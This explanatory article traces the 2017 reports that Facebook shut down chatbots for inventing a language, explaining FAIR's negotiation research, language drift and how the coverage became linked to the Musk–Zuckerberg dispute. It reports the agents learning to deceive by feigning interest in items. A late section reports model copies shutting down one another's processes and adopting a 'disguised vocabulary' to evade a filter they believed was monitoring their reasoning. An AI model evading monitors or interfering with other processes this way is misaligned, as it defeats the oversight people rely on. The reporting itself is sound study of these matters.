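# The 2017 story that Facebook shut down chatbots for inventing a language, and its link to the Musk–Zuckerberg dispute

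## What was reported in 2017, and what Musk and Zuckerberg had said

In late July and early August 2017, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots, Bob and Alice, because they had invented their own language. The chatbots came from a research project on negotiation at the company's laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and were never part of a product for Facebook's users. Many of the reports connected the shutdown with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had been warning about AI in July and had just quarrelled publicly about it with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

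On Monday 31 July, Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*, reposted the opening of a story from the British newspaper the Independent on the robotics site Robohub. According to the Independent, Facebook had shut down two artificial intelligences that seemed to be chatting "in a strange language only they understood". The news agency IANS sent out a fuller version the same day, which Business Standard published as *Facebook shuts down AI system after creating its own language* (2017). In that version, the chatbots were "defying the codes provided", Facebook had to pull the plug "because things got out of hand", and the incident took place "just days after a verbal spat" between Musk and Zuckerberg.

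The IANS story combines four claims:

1. The chatbots invented a language.
2. Humans could not understand it.
3. Facebook shut the chatbots down out of alarm.
4. This happened just after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether the programs invented a language, and whether anyone could follow it, depends on what happened in the laboratory and on how strictly one defines "language". The claim of alarm is about motive, and the main evidence is the researchers' own accounts. The claim about timing can be checked mostly from dates, but it was important to how the story was understood. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opened with Musk's remark that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of AI and went on to the shutdown in the same sentence. A reader could easily take the shutdown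 as proof of Musk's point.

### The laboratory and its methods

Zuckerberg had made AI a priority for Facebook and had hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), to lead its research, as Vanian noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017). The laboratory published its work regularly. On 14 June 2017 it announced its work on negotiation agents, programs that learn to divide a set of items with a partner by exchanging typed messages, and released the code. The research paper followed two days later. Facebook's blog post *Deal or no deal* explained the project to a wider public. FAIR trained the agents in two ways, and the difference between them is important for understanding the later story.

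Supervised learning trains a program to imitate examples, in this case conversations between people. At each point in a conversation, the program predicts what the person would say next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to what the person actually said. VentureBeat's *Facebook AI Research open sources code for basic negotiation bots* described the method similarly, saying that FAIR first observed people negotiating and then trained neural networks to imitate them. A program trained this way tends to sound like a person, but it is not specifically trained to win, and it copies people's bad bargains along with their good ones.

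Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program makes choices and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely. In a negotiation, the reward comes only at the end, when there is a deal or no deal, so training has to assign credit to every word the program produced along the way. If the designers base the reward only on the value of the deal, it doesn't favour good grammar or even ordinary English.

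Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than human partners would sit through, so in self-play the program practises against a copy or version of itself. FAIR's model carried out thousands of negotiations this way. Researchers can let the partner keep learning too, or freeze it.

The IANS phrase about chatbots "defying the codes provided" is hard to make sense of. A program in training follows its code throughout. The training procedure changes only the program's parameters, in whatever direction the examples or the reward favour.

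### The quarrel

Musk and Zuckerberg had argued about AI long before the summer of 2017. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, described a dinner at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto, California, on 19 November 2014. Musk had tweeted a few months earlier that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At the dinner, Zuckerberg, two other Facebook executives and two of the company's AI researchers tried to talk him out of this view. LeCun, who was at the table, remembered Musk's answer as "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Despite his concern, Musk helped to found OpenAI the following year, a laboratory that aimed to create superintelligence (AI that outthinks humans) with safeguards.

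On Saturday 15 July 2017, Musk appeared at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* records a question-and-answer session, though people usually call it a speech. Musk's remarks on AI began as a reply to Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, who had asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs. Musk thought that robots would do everything better than people, but he was more worried that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported the session the same afternoon and took the headline from another of Musk's phrases, "the greatest risk we face as a civilization".

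Musk told the governors that an industry is normally regulated only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass. He accepted this for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures harm some people but not society as a whole. But he said of AI, "By the time we are reactive with AI regulation it is too late." He also argued that no company could be careful alone, because it would expect rivals that kept building AI to crush it, and its shareholders would ask why it was so slow. He wanted regulators to slow all the companies at once by telling them to "pause and make sure this is safe", and to let them continue once the regulators were satisfied. He called regulation "irksome", though, and said he was against too much of it.

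Some of the governors had doubts. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had been trying to cut regulations in his own state, was surprised to hear a proposal for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", as Spokane Public Radio reported in *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, said that he had thought about Musk's warning more than about anything else he heard that weekend. Musk replied to the doubters that government should begin by gaining "insight" into the state of the research, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). This partly answers Ducey's objection, since government would study AI before making rules. But Musk gave the governors little evidence they could examine, beyond his word that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned. He did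 describe a hypothetical case in which an investor tells an AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets on defence companies and starts a war. Vanian traces the example to an earlier documentary by Werner Herzog. The danger in it comes from a goal that leaves out something its owner cares about, not from malice.

Zuckerberg replied eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, in a live video from his back garden in Palo Alto, where he was smoking meat and taking questions from viewers. Rappler printed that date together with the date line of Zuckerberg's own Facebook post, and Axios (2017), writing on the Monday, also placed the broadcast on the Sunday. Some accounts give 24 July, including the timeline that Sneha (2017) compiled in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. A Sunday afternoon in California is already Monday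 in India, which may explain the discrepancy.

A viewer had mentioned an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Without naming Musk, Zuckerberg said that he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found it "pretty irresponsible". IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes him most fully, and includes his argument as well as the widely repeated insult. Zuckerberg said that AI was already helping doctors to diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and that it might eliminate car accidents, still one of the top causes of death. In his view, anyone who argued against AI was therefore arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. He granted that people can use any technology for good or ill and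 that "you need to be careful about how you build it", but he objected to slowing the work down.

Early on Tuesday 25 July, a Twitter user shared a headline about Zuckerberg's remarks, and Musk replied, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He was presumably referring partly to the 2014 dinner. AFP (2017), in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence*, wrote that the debate had "turned personal". That evening Zuckerberg posted congratulations to Facebook researchers on an award at a computer vision conference, without mentioning Musk. He gave a further reason for optimism in the post, which City A.M. quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat*. He said that better basic methods improve many systems at once, from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars.

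Zuckerberg did not discuss regulation itself in any of the quoted remarks. LeCun did, in a comment on the dispute that City A.M. also printed. He accepted that AI raised questions of safety and ethics, but thought it "either crazy or hugely premature" to call for regulation because a superintelligent AI might soon take over the world. He compared this to founding the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of air travel, in 1870, decades before anyone could fly a controllable aeroplane. Speaking in Providence, Musk had used the same agency to argue for regulation, asking whether anybody would now want to get rid of it.

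Musk and Zuckerberg were partly arguing about different things. Zuckerberg was weighing benefits that had begun to arrive, and delaying those would mean more deaths. Musk was talking about more powerful systems that did not yet exist. If their failures could not be undone, waiting for evidence of harm would be a poor policy, however useful the present systems were. A government could study AI research closely without delaying any medical program. Musk took roughly this position on Wednesday 2 August, when he returned to the subject on a Tesla earnings call. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his comments in full. He saw great benefits in AI and was not asking anyone to stop developing it, but he wanted the government to have insight, which "is different from oversight", before it decided on rules. He also complained of "straw man" versions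 of his view. The complaint is fair if it refers to claims that he wanted to stop AI, but he had asked for a pause when he spoke in Providence, and slowing down was what Zuckerberg objected to.

### The order of events

The chatbots do not come up in Musk's answer to Sandoval, in the reported quotations from Zuckerberg's video, in the tweet or in Musk's comments on the earnings call. The dates also cast doubt on the claim that Facebook shut them down just after the quarrel. Facebook's blog post of 14 June, a month before Musk spoke to the governors and nearly six weeks before the tweet, already mentioned that agents had "developed their own language" in training and described what the researchers had done to prevent this. The IANS story itself dated the researchers' discovery to June, a few paragraphs before it placed the incident days after the spat. The wave of news reports did follow the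 quarrel within days.

Early coverage had been calm. AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) reported the research on the day of the announcement and described the agents' bargaining tricks. Corrections began while the shutdown story was still spreading. The technology site Gizmodo published McKay's *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (2017) on 31 July, and The Register published *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) a day later. IANS itself then reported a FAIR researcher's objections in *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), which ran in Business Standard.

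| Date (2017) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | FAIR announces its negotiation agents in a blog post | Facebook; AFP |
| 16 June | The research paper appears | Sneha |
| 14 July | The design site Co.Design prints the exchange between Bob and Alice | Sneha |
| 15 July | Musk calls for early regulation of AI before the US governors | e-Discovery Team |
| 23 July | Zuckerberg calls doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" | Rappler |
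| 25 July | Musk tweets that Zuckerberg's understanding is "limited" | Metz |
| 29–30 July | The websites Inquisitr and Tech Times run the story | Sneha |
| 31 July | IANS sends out its version of the shutdown story | Business Standard |
| 31 July | Dhruv Batra of FAIR objects to the coverage on Facebook | Sneha |
| 31 July | Gizmodo publishes a correction | McKay |
| 1 August | The Register publishes a correction | The Register |
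| 2 August | IANS reports Batra's objections | Business Standard |
| 2 August | Musk says he does not want to stop AI development | Korosec |
| 3 August | BOOM publishes a timeline of how the story spread | Sneha |

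## The experiment: why the chatbots stopped using ordinary English

FAIR set out to build programs that could bargain with people in English. Facebook's research paper on the work, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats, Yann Dauphin, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, is nearly all about how well the programs negotiated. It mentions the departure from English in only a few sentences, as a problem that the researchers encountered during training and worked around.

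### The bargaining game

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has their own values for the items, which add up to 10 points. Every item has some value for at least one player, and some items have value for both, so they can't both get the full 10 points. One game in the paper had four books, two hats and a ball. For one player, each hat was worth 5 points and everything else was worthless. For the other, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The players could learn about each other's values only from the conversation.

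When one player marks the negotiation as finished, both separately state the deal they think they have made. Both score zero if their statements conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns. The players therefore compete for the items but share an interest in understanding each other.

To get examples of human bargaining, Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 15 cents a game plus a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. They collected 5,808 dialogues, which averaged between six and seven turns of seven or eight words each. The players reached a deal in 80.1% of the games and scored 6.0 points on average.

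### From imitation to reward

FAIR first trained its agent on these dialogues with supervised learning. The agent was a recurrent neural network, a program that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Given the agent's item values and the conversation so far, the network assigned each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Another part of the network learned to output the final deal from the finished conversation.

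The agents' vocabulary came from the human dialogues, and FAIR left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times. Later training could change only the probabilities of the words in this vocabulary, so the agents could use English words in new ways but could not invent new ones.

The agent trained only to imitate people wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. People phrase an acceptance in only a few ways, so accepting an offer is often more likely than any particular counter-offer, even when the counter-offer would earn more points.

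FAIR then turned to reinforcement learning. The agent played complete games, and after each one the training procedure gave credit to every word the agent had written:

credit = γ^(T − t) × (deal score − average score)

Here t is the position of the word, T is the length of the conversation, and the average score is a running average over earlier games. The discount factor γ (gamma) was 0.95, which gives more credit to words near the end of the conversation. Suppose the agent scores 8 points and its average is 6. The difference is 2, so a word 10 places before the end gets a credit of 0.95^10 × 2, or about 1.2. The last word gets 2, and a word 50 places before the end gets about 0.15. Training then makes each word more likely in that context, in proportion to its credit. If the agent had scored 4 points, the word 10 places before the end would have got about −1.2, and training would have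 made it less likely.

A word gets the same credit whether or not it is good English. An agent that writes "to me" eight times on the way to a good deal gets positive credit for each repetition, while an agent that writes polite, grammatical English and ends up with nothing gets negative credit for its words. A word that doesn't affect the outcome gains credit in good games and loses it in bad ones, so over many games training neither encourages nor discourages it. Pointless repetition can therefore appear by chance and persist. Batra told the magazine Fast Company, in an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

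### Why two learning agents drift together

The formula doesn't fully explain why the chatbots stopped using ordinary English, because FAIR also used it for the published agents, which kept to English. The agent's practice partner also mattered.

Suppose both agents are learning, and one of them writes a garbled offer. Its partner happens to settle on a division that suits them both. Training then makes the first agent more likely to write the same garble and the partner more likely to respond in the same way, so the garble works a little better the next time. No person is taking part, so it doesn't matter that a person wouldn't understand the exchange. The rule about conflicting statements rewards the agents for understanding each other, whether or not they use English. Researchers call the result language drift, the gradual departure from ordinary human usage when training rewards a program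 for results and not for its wording.

This explanation is an inference from how the agents were rewarded. The paper reports only that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". Lewis gave Snopes a compatible explanation. He said that in some early experiments the team rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and that over many practice games they "started using words in ways that people wouldn't". He said this was neither important nor particularly surprising.

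FAIR prevented the drift in two ways. First, it paired the learning agent with a copy of the imitation-only agent whose parameters were fixed. This partner had learned only from people and could not adapt to a private code, so an agent that departed too far from English would tend to lose deals. Second, after every four reinforcement updates, FAIR made one imitation update on a small batch of human dialogues, which pulled the agent's wording back towards theirs. The reinforcement stage used 4,086 simulated conversations.

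Lewis told Snopes that the team had used established techniques to reward the chatbots "for using English correctly". In the paper, though, the reward still depended only on the deal, and the imitation updates served in place of a reward for English. Lewis and colleagues did not report testing each measure separately, so it isn't clear how much either contributed.

Together the measures worked fairly well. The evidence is perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text that people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On test dialogues that FAIR had kept out of training, the imitation-only agent had a perplexity of 5.47, and reinforcement learning raised this to 5.86, so the agent had become slightly worse at predicting what people wrote. Lewis and colleagues pointed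 out that this need not mean worse English, since an agent with a different strategy will also write different things. They published no perplexity for the pair of agents that drifted, so nobody can compare the two cases this way.

### Planning ahead, and the results

FAIR also let some agents plan. Before each turn, a planning agent generated ten candidate messages. It simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, producing both sides' words itself, and sent the candidate with the best average score. FAIR called these simulations dialogue rollouts. They affected what the agent wrote in a particular game but didn't change its parameters.

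The researchers tested four agents on people, who believed that they were bargaining with other people. Few of them appeared to notice otherwise.

| Agent | Average score, agent to person, all games | Average score, agent to person, games with a deal | Games with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
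| Imitation and planning | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

FAIR's best agent, which combined all three methods, was the only one that outscored its human partners, partly because it left them with fewer points. Its own average of 4.6 was slightly below the imitation-only agent's 4.7, because more than two in five of its games ended without a deal. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often preferred zero points to giving in. The agent that used planning without reinforcement learning scored the most points. The imitation-only agent was a softer opponent than people were, and the best agent beat it by 8.3 to 4.2 and reached a deal in 94.4% of games. Practice with such a partner prepared the agent poorly for people, so the fixed partner that helped to preserve its English may also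 have taught it to push too hard.

The researchers also found many cases, all in readable English, in which an agent feigned interest in worthless items. In the game with four books, two hats and a ball, only the hats had any value for the agent. It began by offering the person the ball and asking for everything else. The person refused. The agent then asked for only the hats, which looked like a concession, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. Such a bluff requires less than the word "deceive" suggests. A planning agent sends whichever message leads to the highest simulated score, so it can find a bluff without any explicit model of what the other player believes. The paper gives no count of how often this happened.

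### Bob and Alice

The paper calls the two programs A and B, not Bob and Alice, and does not include the exchange that made the experiment famous. The Atlantic printed that exchange on 20 June 2017, in an article by Adrienne LaFrance that also appeared as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). Bob opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating the last two words. Over six turns each, Bob varies the number of times he writes "i", while Alice switches between "zero" and "a ball" but otherwise hardly changes. In July, Fast Company's design site printed Bob's opening as "I can can I I everything else".

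LaFrance observed that the agents didn't seem to be making progress, but a spokesperson for the laboratory told her that, according to Facebook's data, such conversations sometimes still ended in successful negotiations. The spokesperson added that when the researchers adjusted the model, the agents sometimes developed bad strategies even though people could understand what they wrote.

The word "sometimes" in these statements could mean one conversation in ten or nine in ten. Facebook did not publish a comparison of the drifted agents' scores with those of English-speaking agents, or of how many words each needed to reach a deal. No published measurement supports the claim that the code was more efficient than English, and an exchange in which Alice repeats two words until her message runs out does not seem brief.

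No one published a decoding of the exchange. "Balls have zero to me" might mean that balls are worth nothing to Alice, but readers can't check this because the printed exchange leaves out the items, their values and the final deal. A proper test would compare many conversations to see whether the number of repetitions rises and falls with the number of items an agent asks for. Researchers could also alter a message and see whether the partner then states a different deal. Neither the paper nor Facebook's blog post reports any such test.

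Batra told Fast Company that agents "will drift off understandable language and invent codewords for themselves". To illustrate how such a code could work, he described one agent repeating the word "the" five times and its partner taking this as a request for five of an item. Many readers took his remark as a decoding of the printed exchange, and Snopes presented it as showing that the agents' usage was "easily decipherable", although the word "the" doesn't occur anywhere in that exchange.

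Batra also thought it perfectly possible for a single token, the unit of text a program handles, "to mean a very complicated thought", as quoted in The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand*. People break ideas into simpler parts, he said, because human cognition has limits. This too is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't show what Alice's "to me" meant, if anything.

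On the day the Atlantic article appeared, Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* that the exchange was strikingly like what Google Translate produced from certain kinds of nonsense input. He had titled an earlier post on the subject "The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere". Neural networks that write one word at a time can fall into such loops without conveying anything. Both explanations could be partly right, since Alice's switch from "zero" to "a ball" might have carried information while the repetition was only noise.

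### The same effect in later experiments

Other researchers were already studying emergent communication, in which programs develop their own signals while solving a task together. Lewis and colleagues cited some of this work, including a 2017 study by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel. Unlike FAIR's agents, which had started from English and drifted away from it, the agents in this study started with symbols that had no meaning. In a simulated world, they came to use particular symbols for particular places, actions and other agents, and combined them into simple instructions. When they had no symbols to use, they turned to something like pointing, as Nextgov also described.

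A code can work well without resembling a human language. Satwik Kottur, José Moura, Stefan Lee and Batra showed this later in 2017 with pairs of agents that had to exchange information about an object's colour, shape and style. The agents solved the task almost perfectly with most of the codes they invented, but people could not readily interpret the codes, which did not build meanings from reusable parts. The codes became more like language only when the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate. This makes it plausible that Bob and Alice's messages carried some information, but does not show that they did.

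More recent cases involve a single model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. As in FAIR's formula, training compared each score with an average, in this case over 16 answers to the same question. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

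For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek introduced what it called a language consistency reward, which was the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward during training. To test the effect, it trained a smaller model with and without the language reward. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left the mathematics results about the same and made the coding results slightly worse.

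R1-Zero had no partner learning alongside it, so a reward that doesn't depend on wording can be enough to let the wording drift. The drift was milder than Bob and Alice's. DeepSeek attributed the language mixing to the several languages in the model's original training data, and a reader who knows both English and Chinese could follow much of it. The small drop in coding scores is some evidence that keeping to one language hurts performance, but it comes from one comparison on a small model.

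Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a more extreme case in 2026. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it used other Claude models to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In a few reinforcement-learning tasks with long stretches of reasoning, the model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. In the worst case, a card puzzle near the end of training, it would start in ordinary language and gradually shift to incomprehensible strings of card symbols, arrows and skulls, with the occasional German swear word. It usually returned to normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. The finished model rarely wrote passages that were almost completely illegible, but its reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models.

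DeepSeek isolated the cause by removing its language reward, but Anthropic reported no comparable experiment. The pattern still fits the same explanation, since the text became strangest where the model was reasoning at length and nobody was due to read it. The review found no clear sign of deception in these transcripts.

In a separate incident, Anthropic did record agents changing their vocabulary on purpose. Because of a faulty setup, several copies of Mythos 5 working on mathematics problems shared a workspace and began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly assumed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

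## The news coverage: how the story changed and how Musk came into it

When FAIR announced its negotiation agents on 14 June 2017, reporters wrote about the bargaining. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook made an almost sneaky AI that negotiates better deals for itself* (2017) described a program that could weigh several outcomes and give something up to get a better deal. On 31 July the same site covered the same research under the headline *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017). The second article reported no new experiment and was based on a mid-July magazine article that many other sites were also using by then.

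### From "tweak" to "shut down"

Adrienne LaFrance of the Atlantic devoted a separate article to the bots' drift from English. By 16 June, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) had quoted LaFrance on "a buried line" in Facebook's report that offered "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". In a follow-up on 20 June, which Nextgov republished, LaFrance wrote that the researchers "had to tweak their model" so they could follow the bots. This wording is loose but reasonable, since FAIR did change the training. LaFrance also mentioned that many readers of the first article had been uneasy as well as impressed.

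Other June reports were light-hearted. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), the bots were creating a language, "well, kinda", and most of it was gibberish. On 26 June, *A Facebook AI unexpectedly created its own unique language* (2017), from the Greek site Protothema, compared the news to the Terminator films, in which a computer network turns on humanity. Musk spoke to the governors 19 days later, so his speech did not prompt the comparison.

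Most of the later reports go back to an article that Wilson (2017) published on 14 July on Co.Design, Fast Company magazine's design site. It included interviews with Batra and Lewis, the exchange between Bob and Alice, and a headline about whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages. Near the top, Wilson wrote that the researchers had realised their bots were chattering in a new language. The next sentence was "Then they stopped it." In context, "it" is the chattering, and further down Wilson explained that Facebook had "opted to require its negotiation bots to speak in plain old English". But anyone who read only the opening could take "it" to mean the bots or the whole experiment. When Sneha asked about this in August, Wilson answered that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, which probably meant shutting them down briefly, and added that "literalism is difficult" here.

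Wilson also mistakenly called FAIR's method a "generative adversarial network". In a system of that kind, one network produces imitations, for example of photographs, and a second tries to tell them from real examples. Both of FAIR's agents did the same job, writing messages and trying to get a good deal. The Mary Sue repeated the mistake, as did Gizmodo in the article it wrote to calm people down. Both probably relied on Wilson for this point rather than the research paper.

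On 16 July, the day after Musk's speech, the technology forum Slashdot summarised Wilson's article in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017). The summary quoted "Then they stopped it" and did not mention Musk. Readers soon joked about Skynet in the comments.

By Friday 28 July, "stopped it" had become "shut down" in Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*, which credited Co.Design. Two versions of that article's opening paragraph survive. In a blog's copy, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), the researchers acted "when they realized the AI was no longer using English". EEJournal (2017), an electronics site, printed the same first two sentences on 28 July but gave a different reason, "concerns we could lose control of AI". Either Digital Journal changed its wording or EEJournal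 did, but in both cases a news site had given fear as the reason within two weeks of Wilson's article.

Wilson's article offered little basis for this. The nearest thing is one researcher's remark, quoted by Slashdot, that people already struggle to understand how complex AIs think and that conversations between AIs would make this worse. That is a reason to prefer English, but it doesn't show that anyone at FAIR was alarmed. Lewis had given Wilson a more ordinary reason, that the team wanted bots that could talk to people.

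The wording became more dramatic as sites rewrote one another. On 28 July a blog ran *Researchers Pull Plug on AI After It Invents Own Language* (2017), and IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) suggested that Facebook had stopped the AI because it was too good at its job. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* cited Digital Journal as its source, but added that the gibberish had "spooked" the researchers. The most dramatic headline, recorded by Quartz, was the technology site BGR's "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Gizmodo quoted it on 31 July, so the change from "stopped it" to "panic" took at most 17 days.

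Digital Journal also helped spread a supposed translation by comparing Bob's line "i i can i i i everything else" with the English sentence "I'll have three and you have everything else". Eight and a half years later, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gave that sentence as the meaning of such a line. Bob writes "i" five times, and no published test shows that three of them are a number. IFLScience had warned that the counting interpretation could be wrong.

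### Tech Times, IANS and an old report from June

Sneha traced most of the Indian coverage back through three reports. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr combined the exchange from Wilson's article with the Skynet comparison. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr in its report on 30 July, and IANS cited Tech Times the next day.

The phrase "Things got out of hand" came from Tech Times. The Santiago Times ran an unsourced text containing the main sentences that IANS quoted from Tech Times, so the text is probably close to the original. There, the next sentence explains that the AI had merely stopped using English and had not started shutting down computers around the world. A little later, the researchers decide to shut the systems down "and then force them to speak to each other only in English", so by this account the shutdown was not permanent.

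IANS kept both sentences but mixed them with older material. In the version Business Standard published, the bots "began to deviate from the scripted norms" and turned out to be "incredibly crafty negotiators". Both phrases appear in The Next Web's article of 19 June. IANS left out "well, kinda" and the remark that the language was mostly gibberish. Its own phrase, "defying the codes provided", may be a garbled version of "scripted norms".

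This mixture probably also explains why the IANS story contradicts itself about dates. IANS took the June discovery from the old report and the shutdown from the new one, and treated them as separate events several weeks apart. But FAIR had described both the drift and its remedy in the same blog post on 14 June.

The Next Web's phrases also appeared elsewhere. TechSpective (2017) wrote that the chatbots had "deviated from the script". The Daily Mail went further, according to the extracts in TruePublica's *Robots Inventing Own Language Is Fake News* (2017). The Next Web had described agents "left to converse freely", but the Mail wrote that the bots were "left alone" and that "when the experimenters returned" they found a brand new language. If the Mail was working from the June article, it had turned a description of training into a story about scientists returning to an unexpected discovery.

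### The British newspapers

The Register reported that the excitement peaked on Monday 31 July. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the Mirror also covered the story. In Australia, the television channel Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The Independent revised its article soon after publishing it, and both versions survive as copies on other sites. In the first, which Kirkpatrick reposted on 31 July, the newspaper wrote that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences". In the second, which another site reprinted as *FB shuts down AI robots after they start talking to each other* (Griffin, 2017), it wrote that Facebook "abandoned an experiment" involving "two artificially intelligent programs". The newspaper also added a sentence denying that the researchers had panicked and a note explaining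 the change. In both, it blamed the idea of frightened researchers on reports "elsewhere". It kept "shut down" in its own headline.

On 1 August the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune published a rewrite of the Independent's story, *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting'* (2017). It included Lewis's explanation that the team wanted bots "who could talk to people", but not the denial of panic. If the Express Tribune worked from the first version of the Independent's story, the Independent had printed the real reason from the start, but well below an opening that suggested a more frightening one.

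The Sun published its story just after midnight on 1 August. In *Facebook shuts off AI experiment where bots had spoken*, Beal and Jehring (2017) wrote that the researchers "pulled the plug when they realised what was happening". They compared the episode to The Terminator and quoted a robotics professor's warning about military bots. They also briefly quoted Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for work on the dangers of AI, who thought there was "nothing to worry about in the short term".

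The Sun reported that Facebook halted the experiment because it was "not what they set out to investigate". *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* (Rash, 2017) reports a fuller answer from a Facebook spokesperson, who said the researchers "had the systems stop creating their own language" because that wasn't what they had set out to investigate. The two quotations are so similar that they probably come from the same statement. The spokesperson was explaining why the researchers stopped the language, but the Sun applied the reason to the whole experiment. Readers of Wilson's "Then they stopped it" could make the same mistake.

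The website of KFYO, an American radio station, added the claim that the researchers were afraid when it retold Beal and Jehring's story. Its article, *Spooky Artificial Intelligence Experiment At Facebook Shut Down*, names the Sun as its source but says the scientists "were frightened because they could not understand what the machines were saying", which Beal and Jehring did not write. Technology sites also added fear to the story, so it was introduced at least twice.

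### How Musk came into it

Many reports put the quarrel alongside the chatbot story. The Sun quoted Musk's comment on Zuckerberg's "limited" understanding near the end of its article. A repost that preserves the captions, *Ai Talk to Each Other Facebook Shutdown Communication* (2021), shows that the article also included a picture of the two men. Global News' *Facebook pulls plug on AI bots after they start inventing their own* had a video about the feud at the top, although its text correctly explained that nobody had feared a robot plot. These reports make no false claim about Musk, but they don't explain what the quarrel has to do with the experiment.

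Other articles used the chatbots to support Musk's argument. After mentioning Skynet, the text in the Santiago Times suggested that "perhaps" Musk was right about AI. HotHardware's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate* attributed Musk's warnings to "this sort of uncertainty" and quoted his comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". Musk made that comparison in 2014, well over two years before FAIR published its experiment.

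IANS linked the "incident" to the quarrel by saying it happened just days afterwards. Tracy made the same mistake in the Daily Dot article *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, which placed the "incident" a few days after Zuckerberg had criticised the naysayers. Facebook published its blog post about the drift and its remedy 31 days before Musk's speech and 41 days before the tweet, so anything that could be called a shutdown was over before the quarrel began.

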